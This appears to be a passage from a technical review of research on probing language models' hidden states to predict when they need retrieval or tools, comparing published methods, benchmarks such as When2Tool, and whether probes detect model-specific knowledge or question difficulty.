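Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight published systems for adaptive retrieval and 27 general measures of uncertainty on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 questions from each of six collections. The published systems did not include Probing-RAG or any other probe trained on a model's errors. The closest was SeaKR, which compares the hidden states of repeated answers.

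The study measured how many questions each system answered correctly and, separately, how well each method's score predicted whether the model's unaided answer was right. The second ability, recognition, is reported below as AUROC. Mean entropy, one of the 27 uncertainty measures, is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
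|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

SeaKR had the best AUROC in the table on the three collections of simple questions, which suggests that hidden states carry useful information about single facts. On multi-step questions it did little better than guessing, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it did worse than guessing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may reflect less of what the model knows when a question is complex. SeaKR may also do poorly on these questions because it scores one reasoning step at a time, while the need label depends on the final answer. Mean entropy was more dependable across the six collections,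 and it needs neither hidden states nor repeated answers.

The next table gives averages for the three simple and three multi-step collections, with the number of calls to the language model and searches per question:

| Method | Simple: right | Model calls | Searches | Multi-step: right | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 1.0 | 0 | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Search once | 47.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
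| SeaKR | 44.3% | 14.6 | 1.0 | 31.3% | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 33.6% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 34.0% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Mean entropy | 48.7% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 29.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

SeaKR identified simple questions that the model could answer, but it still searched once for every simple question because its uncertainty score was always above the threshold. Yao and colleagues had chosen that threshold for an older model, Llama-2-7B. Such a threshold may not suit a newer model, even if the score still ranks questions well. SeaKR therefore made nearly 15 model calls per question and still gave fewer right answers than searching once.

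DRAGIN, by contrast, was among the best at answering even though its recognition was close to guessing. It typically searched two or three times per question and rewrote its queries along the way, so it had little need to know which questions the model could already answer. Good answers can also come from better queries, more searches or a better choice of passages. Yao and colleagues found that choosing how to use the retrieved text improved SeaKR's answers more than choosing when to search.

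Good recognition can also fail to produce better answers. On MuSiQue, a single search did not make the model's answers more accurate overall, so even an excellent error detector had little to gain from it. Across the 27 uncertainty measures, the rank correlation between recognition and answer accuracy was 0.65. Measures that compare sampled answers tended to lead to the most accurate answers, while those based on token probabilities tended to be best at recognition.

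Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures beat the published systems on simple questions and match them on multi-step ones with much less computation. The first claim holds up reasonably well, although many of the leads are smaller than the standard error of about two points on each collection. The second is too generous, because on 2WikiMultihopQA the best uncertainty measure reached 38.4% and DRAGIN reached 45.6%. The uncertainty measures triggered a search for nearly every multi-step question, so they scored almost the same as the search-once policy. The comparison also favours them slightly, because the study tried several ways of turning each uncertainty score into a decision and reported the best one.

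The rankings of the published systems changed between studies. In the original 2024 paper, SeaKR beat DRAGIN on all six collections by F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, scoring 36.0 against 30.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, for example. In the later comparison, DRAGIN answered more questions correctly on all six, and each system had the higher F1 on three. Compared with a model that did no search, DRAGIN did worse with Gemma-2B, where it made more than five searches per question, but better on every collection with Llama-3.1-8B, where it made two or three. Part of Probing-RAG's advantage over its rivals may therefore reflect how poorly those rivals suit a 2-billion-parameter model.

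Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested transfer by fitting each uncertainty measure's decision rule on one collection and applying it to another. The share of right answers usually fell by less than 4% of its original value. Recognition sometimes fell much further, and the systems tended to search more often. Extra searches can hide a loss of recognition because searching helps on average on most of these collections.

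The same paper argues that measures based on internal states are harder to generalise because they lead to more complex decision rules. Its transfer test only weakly supports this, since most methods did not differ significantly. The paper's internal-state measures mainly quantify how unusual a hidden state is, so the argument may not apply to a probe trained on right and wrong answers.

### Fewer searches on the Search-o1 questions

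In the Probing-RAG experiments, the system decided whether to search. Sun and colleagues tested Probe&Prefill in a setting closer to current AI agents, where the model can call a search tool any number of times. They took six question sets from Search-o1, a framework for models that search while they reason, and ran Qwen3-4B on 250 test questions from each, except Bamboogle, a small multi-step set with 63. For each set, they trained a separate probe on the half not used for testing.

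Sun and colleagues' main result is a 56% cut in searches on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 670 to 297, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. Searches also fell substantially on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, and accuracy improved. On Natural Questions, the method reduced searches by only 6%, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Sun and colleagues used the test results to choose the threshold for each dataset.

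A more demanding comparison is with one of their own baselines, a prompt that tells the model it must use the tool. Adding up the right answers and searches over all 1,313 questions gives:

| Method | Right answers | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 507 | 3,096 |
| Prompt that makes tool use mandatory | 509 | 1,660 |
| Probe&Prefill, τ = 0.1 | 513 | 1,847 |
| Probe&Prefill, τ = 0.3 | 507 | 1,650 |
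| Probe&Prefill, τ = 0.5 | 482 | 1,570 |

The mandatory-use prompt did as well as Probe&Prefill at τ = 0.3 without using a probe. This is surprising, because an instruction to search should not reduce searching. The model made 3.2 searches per HotpotQA question with the default prompt, 1.5 with the mandatory-use prompt, and 1.6 with Probe&Prefill at τ = 0.1. Both methods apparently saved searches mainly by stopping the model from searching repeatedly, rather than by identifying questions that needed no search.

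At a low threshold, Probe&Prefill starts most replies with "I need to use a tool for this question." That sentence may have the same effect as the prompt. Sun and colleagues did not report adding it to every reply, a test that would separate the effect of the wording from that of the probe.

TriviaQA offers better evidence for the probe itself. At τ = 0.3, Probe&Prefill made 211 searches for 250 questions and got 68.0% right, while the mandatory-use prompt made 289 and got 68.8% right. The probe saved more than a quarter of the searches and got only two fewer questions right. It also had its highest AUROC on TriviaQA, where many of the questions are within the model's parametric knowledge.

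The probe's ranking carried over well to new questions. Sun and colleagues took the probe trained on their own benchmark of tool tasks, which includes arithmetic and code as well as facts, and applied it to the six sets without retraining:

| Question set | AUROC, trained on the tool benchmark | AUROC, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.731 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 |
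| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Bamboogle | 0.675 | 0.802 |
| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 |

Using the general probe lowered AUROC by only about 0.03 on average. This looks more encouraging than Probing-RAG's results on unfamiliar collections, but AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks questions. A complete system also depends on its threshold and on what its searches find, and either can fail on a new collection even if the probe still ranks questions well. A designer moving to a new kind of question should therefore retune the threshold before deciding that the probe needs retraining.

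### When the model reasons at length

The retrieval experiments above used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Greater size alone does not seem to remove the information that probes rely on. On their tool benchmark, Sun and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.936 for Llama-3.3-70B, higher than for the 1.7-billion-parameter model they tested. Long reasoning before the answer may be a bigger problem for probes than model size.

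Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They had the model attempt mathematics problems five times and took the most common answer. Probes then tried to predict from the prompt's hidden states whether that answer would be right:

| Reasoning setting | Right answers | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
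|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems. This makes sense because the probe reads the prompt before the model writes any reasoning, and a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to correct or introduce an error. The nonlinear probe regained accuracy at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still present but can no longer be separated by a flat boundary.

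The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The nonlinear probe was no better than the linear one at the medium setting. In a related test, where probes predicted the share of attempts that would succeed, the correlation at the high setting was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the nonlinear one. On programming tasks, the linear probe was better at all three settings, and its AUROC fell only from 0.71 at low to 0.69 at high.

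The AUROC figures for mathematics are also noisy, because a strong model fails on few problems. Each figure is an average over three problem sets, one of which is the 2025 AIME, with 30 problems. At the high setting the model solved 93.3% of these and failed on two, so a third of the averaged score depends on how the probe ranked those two problems against the other 28.

A weak probe can still be worth using when the alternatives differ greatly in cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five options, two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. On the MATH collection, this routing matched the accuracy of the high setting at about 70% lower cost. The result applies to retrieval only by analogy, because they used the probes to choose between models rather than to decide whether to search, and because mathematics depends less on missing facts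 than trivia does.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) is a little closer to retrieval, because its Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models can ask a teacher questions when they need help. It describes its hidden-state probe as "reasonably calibrated to actual correctness".

Long reasoning also makes it harder to choose between Probe&Prefill and Probing-RAG. Probe&Prefill has to predict the outcome of the reasoning before it happens. Probing-RAG discards a long chain of reasoning whenever it rejects a draft, and generating that chain could easily take more compute than a search.

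## If the need is visible inside, why does the model not act on it?

Researchers can train two probes on the same hidden states. A need probe is trained to predict whether the model would fail unaided. An action probe is trained on records of the model's behaviour to predict whether it is about to call a tool. If the model called tools exactly when it needed them, the two probes would be trained on identical labels.

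Cheng and colleagues trained both kinds for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used their ten-attempt need labels for TruthfulQA, with a search tool, and for 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator. The problems ranged from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations. The arithmetic results were:

| Model | Called the tool when it needed help | Called the tool when it did not | Decisions that did not match need |
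|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on those it could not. On TruthfulQA, 30.8% to 41.8% of decisions about whether to search did not match need. A model that never searched would have had a lower mismatch rate, because only 26% to 31% of the questions needed help, but it would also have left every error uncorrected. The mismatch rate does not show this because it counts an unnecessary search and a missed one equally.

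### Need and action as directions

A linear probe could often detect both signals. On arithmetic, the need probe had a Matthews correlation above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA, it reached that level at far fewer positions, mainly near the last token in the Llama models. A long calculation looks harder than a short one, but a question about an obscure fact can look just like one about a famous fact. The action probe did well almost everywhere. In a further test on Llama-3.1-70B, it passed 0.4 at 90% of the layer and token positions on TruthfulQA, compared with 40% for the need probe.

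Cheng and colleagues then compared the directions of the two probes. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the need probe has weights (1, 0) while the action probe has weights (0, 1). A question with the hidden state (2, −1) gets a need score of 2 and an action score of −1, so the model needs help but does not call a tool. Raising the first number to 10 would raise the need score to 10 but leave the action score at −1, because the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), with a cosine of 0. If the action weights were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the cosine would be 0.6, the action score for the original hidden state would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the model would call the tool.

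In the real models, the two directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes the first word of its reply. In the final layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on TruthfulQA. The two Qwen models had noticeably higher cosines on arithmetic at some earlier positions, but the cosines fell again near the output.

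The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, like that of the largest model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude. Two need probes trained on different halves of TruthfulQA might also point in quite different directions, and their cosine would be a useful baseline. Orthogonal probes can even agree perfectly. If the two numbers in every hidden state in the example were equal, such as (2, 2) or (−1, −1), both probes would give every question the same score. The mismatch in behaviour is better evidence that need and action diverge.

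### Where the mismatch arises

Cheng and colleagues compared each question's need label with the need probe's prediction and the model's action, for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the model did the opposite, even when the probe's score was close to 0 or 1. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

The tracing seems to include the 70% of questions that trained the probe, so memorised labels may make recognition look better than it is. A second experiment avoids this problem. On held-out questions, Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise, so every remaining mismatch was the probe's own error:

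| Model and task | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides | Minimum share of the model's mismatches where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which every probe error falls on a question where the model's decision was also a mismatch. Even then, 32.2 of the 41.6 points of mismatch for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic arise between recognition and action, so the claim that most mismatches arise there holds for arithmetic. It may also hold for factual questions, which matter more for retrieval, but in the worst case only a third to a half of those mismatches arise between recognition and action.

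### When2Tool

Sun and colleagues found a similar gap with When2Tool, their benchmark of 18 simulated environments, of which 15 require one step and three require a chain of three steps. The environments test whether a model can do a calculation, knows a fact or can follow a long procedure without mistakes. An easy factual task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to give the "coolant class" of Taskforce Nimbus-73, which does not exist outside the benchmark. Without tools, the six models tested averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

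The need probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on the one-step tasks, but the models still called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly reduced calls, but it also removed necessary ones. Probe&Prefill, which uses the probe's score to choose a response prefix, was more selective. These are the average changes from the default prompt, with a threshold of 0.5 for Probe&Prefill:

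| Tasks | "Use sparingly": calls per task | "Use sparingly": accuracy | Probe&Prefill: calls per task | Probe&Prefill: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.66 | −1.1 points |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 points | −0.54 | −3.4 points |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |
| All | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −0.48 | −1.7 points |

Overall, Probe&Prefill cut calls by 38%. Sun and colleagues also tried choosing the prefix by how likely Qwen3-4B was to begin its reply with a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, the system got 85.6% of tasks right with this signal and 90.4% with the need probe. So a model's inclination to call a tool is a poorer guide to need than its hidden states are.

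One possible cause of the gap is that models learn to call tools from examples of other agents' calls, which do not reflect the models' own weaknesses. But correcting the examples did not close the gap. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that showed a direct answer where the model could succeed alone and a tool call where it could not. The model then made 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94. A different training method might work better.

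### Why a model may ignore the prefix

The average loss was 1.7 points, but results varied widely between models. Changes for the four Qwen models ranged from +0.1 to −4.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, falling from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. Excluding Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points.

A prefix only adds words to the text that the model continues. The list of tools and the question are still in the input, and they may raise the log-odds of a tool call more than the prefix lowers them. For example, if the log-odds are 6 and the prefix "I can solve this directly" lowers them by 4, to 2, the model still calls the tool 88% of the time. In a model that starts at 2, the same prefix lowers the log-odds to −2, and the rate falls to 12%.

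Sun and colleagues blame the Llama models' poor instruction-following, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest a more specific problem. Beginning a reply in ordinary prose may make it harder for these models to switch to the exact format of a tool call. At a threshold of 0.1, where most replies should begin "I need to use a tool", the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B was still only 69.2%. With the hard prefix, which starts the tool call itself, it was 79.9%. The opening sentence seems to account for most of the lost accuracy, whatever the probe decides. In another test, Sun and colleagues asked the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Both Llama models wrote that they intended to call one but almost never produced a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 31.2%.

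This doesn't happen on every task. On the three-step tasks, Probe&Prefill raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40% to 60%, with 35% more calls. The gain for Llama-3.3-70B on one-step tasks is also weak evidence about the probe, because the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold, so adding either sentence apparently helped.

### A probe for someone else's decisions

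In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a "Tool-Need Probe" for two larger open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probe's input comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero, so that people can inspect the active ones. On test data with nearly equal numbers of the two classes, the probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the ordinary hidden states were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater preferred features that an auditor could examine.

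This probe is trained on records of multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. A step counts as needing a tool if the record gives a tool call as the correct next action. The label therefore reflects what the dataset treats as the right decision for any model, not what the model being probed did. Nobody checked whether GPT-OSS or Gemma would have failed without the tool, so the labels don't measure need, despite the probe's name.

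When GPT-OSS worked through held-out records itself, it skipped 34% of the expected tool calls. The probe flagged about 75% of those skipped calls, so it is useful for warning that a call has been missed. But in the main test it flagged nearly the same share, 74%, of all steps with an expected call, so its score seems to be a poor predictor of whether the model will make the call.

Tatsat and Shater also set the ten most important features to zero, which reversed the probe's prediction on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS. They removed the features only from the probe's input and did not change the language model's own computation. As they acknowledge, the test shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

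### Does the model "know"?

Sun and colleagues show that a probe can predict failure from a model's hidden states. They conclude that models "already know" when they need tools, but a model may never use the information that the probe detects. A probe could probably also recover a question's length from the hidden states, and that would not be evidence that length determines the answer.

Anyone who wants to fix the model needs to know whether it uses the need signal weakly or not at all. Strengthening the signal might be enough if the model already uses it, but otherwise training has to connect the signal to the model's behavior. The distinction hardly matters for a retrieval system, which can act on the probe's score directly.

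Only an intervention can tell these cases apart. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two kinds. Amnesic probing removes the information from the hidden state and checks whether behaviour changes. Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one input into another and checks whether the second input then produces the first one's behaviour. If models use a need signal, removing it should make their tool calls less sensitive to need, and copying it from a question they can't answer into one they can should produce an unnecessary call. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

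*Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, found that deleting the direction of one probe leaves the information in place, so a newly trained probe can still find it. A thorough test of removing the information has to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance.

A probe may also rely on features other than those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

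Cheng and colleagues pushed hidden states along the action direction, which stopped 95% to 100% of unnecessary tool calls and produced 66% to 100% of the missing ones, so this direction can control behaviour. They did not push along the need direction, arguing that no output faithfully shows what a model internally believes. That seems too pessimistic, because an experimenter could push along the need direction and count tool calls, which are an output.

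### Interventions on related signals

The closest experiment to that test is in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, where Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ranked questions by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a tool call. They subtracted the average hidden state of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth. Adding multiples of the resulting direction moved the call rate of Qwen3-4B from near zero to over 90%. On a set of obscure factual questions, steering raised accuracy from 29%, when the model almost never searched, to 56%, at about 1.1 searches per question.

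The extra searches were mostly for questions about little-known subjects, even though the direction was derived from the model's search calls and not from its errors. This suggests that something related to knowledge influences the decision once the model is more inclined to search. Chen and colleagues estimated what the model knew from the popularity of a subject's Wikipedia page, so the link to the model's actual errors is indirect.

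Chen and colleagues also removed the direction from Gemma-4-E4B, a model that searches too much. Its search rate rose from 95% to 99% on questions about rare subjects and from 69% to 97% on questions about popular ones. They conclude that this direction carries the signal separating known from unknown questions. But with both rates close to 100%, there is almost no room for a difference between them. Each group had 100 questions, so the result depends on one question about a rare subject and three about popular ones for which the model didn't search. A better test would fix the direction at a value that keeps the overall search rate near 50%.

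The evidence is stronger for a related decision, whether to answer or abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. They built a direction from the difference between confident and unconfident answers. Pushing the model towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it towards high confidence reduced the abstention rate to 7.0%.

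The direction may encode the decision to abstain as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar effect in Gemma 4 31B, where pushing along a direction linked to the model's stated confidence, after removing the part it shares with token probabilities, changed how often the model abstained. Confidence also differs from correctness. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the questions without the option to abstain, a probe on the hidden states just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

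*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) comes closest to changing what a model treats as known. It found sparse-autoencoder features that are active almost only for familiar names, and others that are active almost only for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening a "known" feature while asking about an invented athlete made the model more likely to make up an answer. An internal signal of familiarity therefore seems to affect whether a model answers. But a model can recognise a footballer's name without being able to give the player's date of birth, and a need probe must detect those cases too.

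## Does the probe detect the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

Suppose a probe gives a high need score to the question of who coaches Forest Green Rovers. The hidden state may encode that this particular model failed to recall the name, or only that the question concerns a small football club, which any capable reader could see and which makes most models likely to fail. A probe could do well on an ordinary test set in either case, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of the two it detects.

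A probe that detects only difficulty will wrongly predict that the model needs outside information when it happens to have learned an obscure fact, and the probe may fail when the questions change. But a probe can detect difficulty from other models' hidden states too, so a probe on one model could predict another's errors, even those of a closed model.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B without using Llama at all. They passed each question through a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold many facts, and trained a classifier on its output. They also trained a small network on Llama's own hidden states with the same labels. They then repeated both tests on refined question sets, which left out binary-choice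 questions (HotpotQA), tested on subject areas absent from training (ParaRel and Explain), or did both (Mintaka). The figures are AUROC:

| Question set | Text encoder, original | Hidden states, original | Text encoder, refined | Hidden states, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

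On the original sets, the encoder alone achieved between 56% and 84% of the hidden-state probe's advantage over guessing. Llama did well in some subject areas and badly in others, so recognising the area already helped to predict whether it would answer correctly. Question format also helps, because even a blind guess on a binary-choice question has a 50% chance of being right. Incomplete answer keys create patterns too. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a classifier can learn that questions of this type tend to be labelled wrong.

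The hidden states kept a lead of 0.07 to 0.18 on the refined sets. Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which probably gives the model too much credit. A large model can distinguish a famous club from an obscure one, which a tiny encoder may not be able to do, but fame is still a property of the question.

They also told Llama to answer in one word and made predictions using only the probabilities at the first answer token. On the three refined sets with short answers, this scored 0.73 to 0.76, slightly better than the hidden-state probe.

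Sun and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain the results of Probe&Prefill. In their comparison of need labels with the benchmark's easy and hard labels, described earlier, need labels also did better when more tool calls were allowed. The system got 88.5% of tasks right with 0.58 calls per task using need labels, and 85.5% with 0.64 calls using difficulty labels. However, neither probe was better at every setting, and an easy-or-hard label is a crude measure of difficulty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out surface cues.

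Their probes also ranked tasks well within a single difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on the easy tasks alone. The probes could still be using shortcuts, such as recognizing the environment a task comes from, because each level contains tasks from 15 environments and a model may find some environments harder than others.

### Self-probes and external probes

A fairer comparison needs an outside reader about as capable as the model. Ashuach and colleagues used three models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and later added Qwen3-32B. Each answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, all without documents) and two mathematical datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

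To predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, they trained a self-probe on that model's own hidden states and external probes on the hidden states of the other models. Every probe used the hidden state at the last token of the same question. Another external probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model built to represent text rather than to answer questions.

With all four models included, the self-probe had almost no advantage on the full factual test sets. For Llama and both Qwen models, its AUROC ranged from 0.014 below that of the best external probe to 0.002 above it. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better. On GSM1K, the external probes beat the self-probe for every model, by 0.011 to 0.025.

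Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Generalized Correctness Models* with larger models, which they fine-tuned instead of probing. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an MMLU exam question whether Llama would get it right. Llama predicted this correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answer they were judging, Qwen was more accurate than Llama on both models' answers, apparently because it knew more of the correct ones.

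In the first comparison, neither predictor does better than always predicting that Llama is right, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. The comparison therefore can't show whether one of the predictors uses special knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence that models share patterns of error. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight models, and compared it with eight predictors that each learned from a single model's answers. The shared predictor's AUROC was higher by 0.041 on average.

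### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

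Now imagine three flawless probes, each reading something different, and use each to predict whether A is right:

| What the probe reads | AUROC, all 100 questions | AUROC, the 20 disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A can answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How many of the two models can answer | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Whether B can answer | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The probe that reads shared difficulty scores nearly perfectly on the full set but no better than chance on the disputed questions. The probe that reads B's success also scores well on the full set, because A and B usually succeed on the same questions, but on the disputed questions it puts every pair in the wrong order.

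Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all kinds of questions but scored them only on the disputed ones. Training on only the disputed questions would have made the test invalid, because A is right on those exactly when B is wrong. A probe on B's hidden states could learn to predict B's success and reverse its prediction. In the example, it would score 1.00 without any information about A.

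The table shows how far the self-probe led the best external probe on disputed questions, in AUROC averaged over layers:

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Nine of the twelve factual leads were statistically significant. All nine leads of the smaller models were significant before the 32-billion-parameter model was added to the comparison as another external source. No model had an advantage on MATH. A likely reason is that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure, which is available to every model, while the difficulty of a factual question depends on what each model retained from training.

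The factual result is evidence that the probes detect some model-specific information, but not much. The paper also gives each lead as a percentage of the gap between the external probe's score and a perfect score, so the scores can be calculated. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of that gap, which means the external probe scored 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Across the factual collections, the self-probes scored roughly 0.71 to 0.80 on all questions but 0.49 to 0.57 on disputed ones, so a probe on one model could barely predict which of two disagreeing models was right.

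Ashuach and colleagues considered whether disputed questions are simply harder. They argue that greater difficulty would hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more. But the difference was small: on TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the best external probe from about 0.73 to 0.50. Some of the self-probe's lead may also arise because external probes track their own model's success, which predicts the wrong outcome on disputed questions. That would still require hidden states to carry model-specific information, but it would make the lead look more useful than it is.

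Averaging over layers may hide some of the signal. The self-probe had no lead in the early layers, but a reliable lead appeared at about layers 10 to 15 and then grew. At the best layers, the self-probe's lead for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.081. Training the probe on all questions may also hide some of the signal, because the probe then learns mainly what predicts success on most of them, which is shared difficulty.

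In a retrieval system, a lead of 0.02 on a fifth of the questions would be hard to notice. It would matter more in a service whose users mostly ask about niche subjects that one model knows and others don't.

### Familiar names and false memories

Ashuach and colleagues also gave the model only a sentence listing the names and nouns in each question, and used a probe on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The probe kept about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing that it has with the full question on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a little over half on Mintaka. It kept none on GSM1K, as one would expect when the difficulty lies in the calculation.

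Much of what a factual probe detects therefore seems to be familiarity with names. This doesn't fit neatly under either question difficulty or the model's own knowledge, because it depends both on how famous a name is in general and on whether the name appeared often enough in that model's training data for the model to learn it.

Steering with the familiarity features in *Do I Know This Entity?* changed the model's behaviour. It could make the model invent facts about unknown names or refuse questions about known ones. The features came from a base model, before any chat training, but they still changed the refusals of the chat version. Steering also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the final token, so the signal affects recall as well as reflecting how well known the subject is.

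But a model can recall something about a subject and still answer wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) separates two kinds of factual error. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association between Obama and Chicago, but for the wrong relation. When a model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it has no such association to draw on.

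To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the tokens of the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Otherwise it was "unassociated". Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, in AUROC:

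| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
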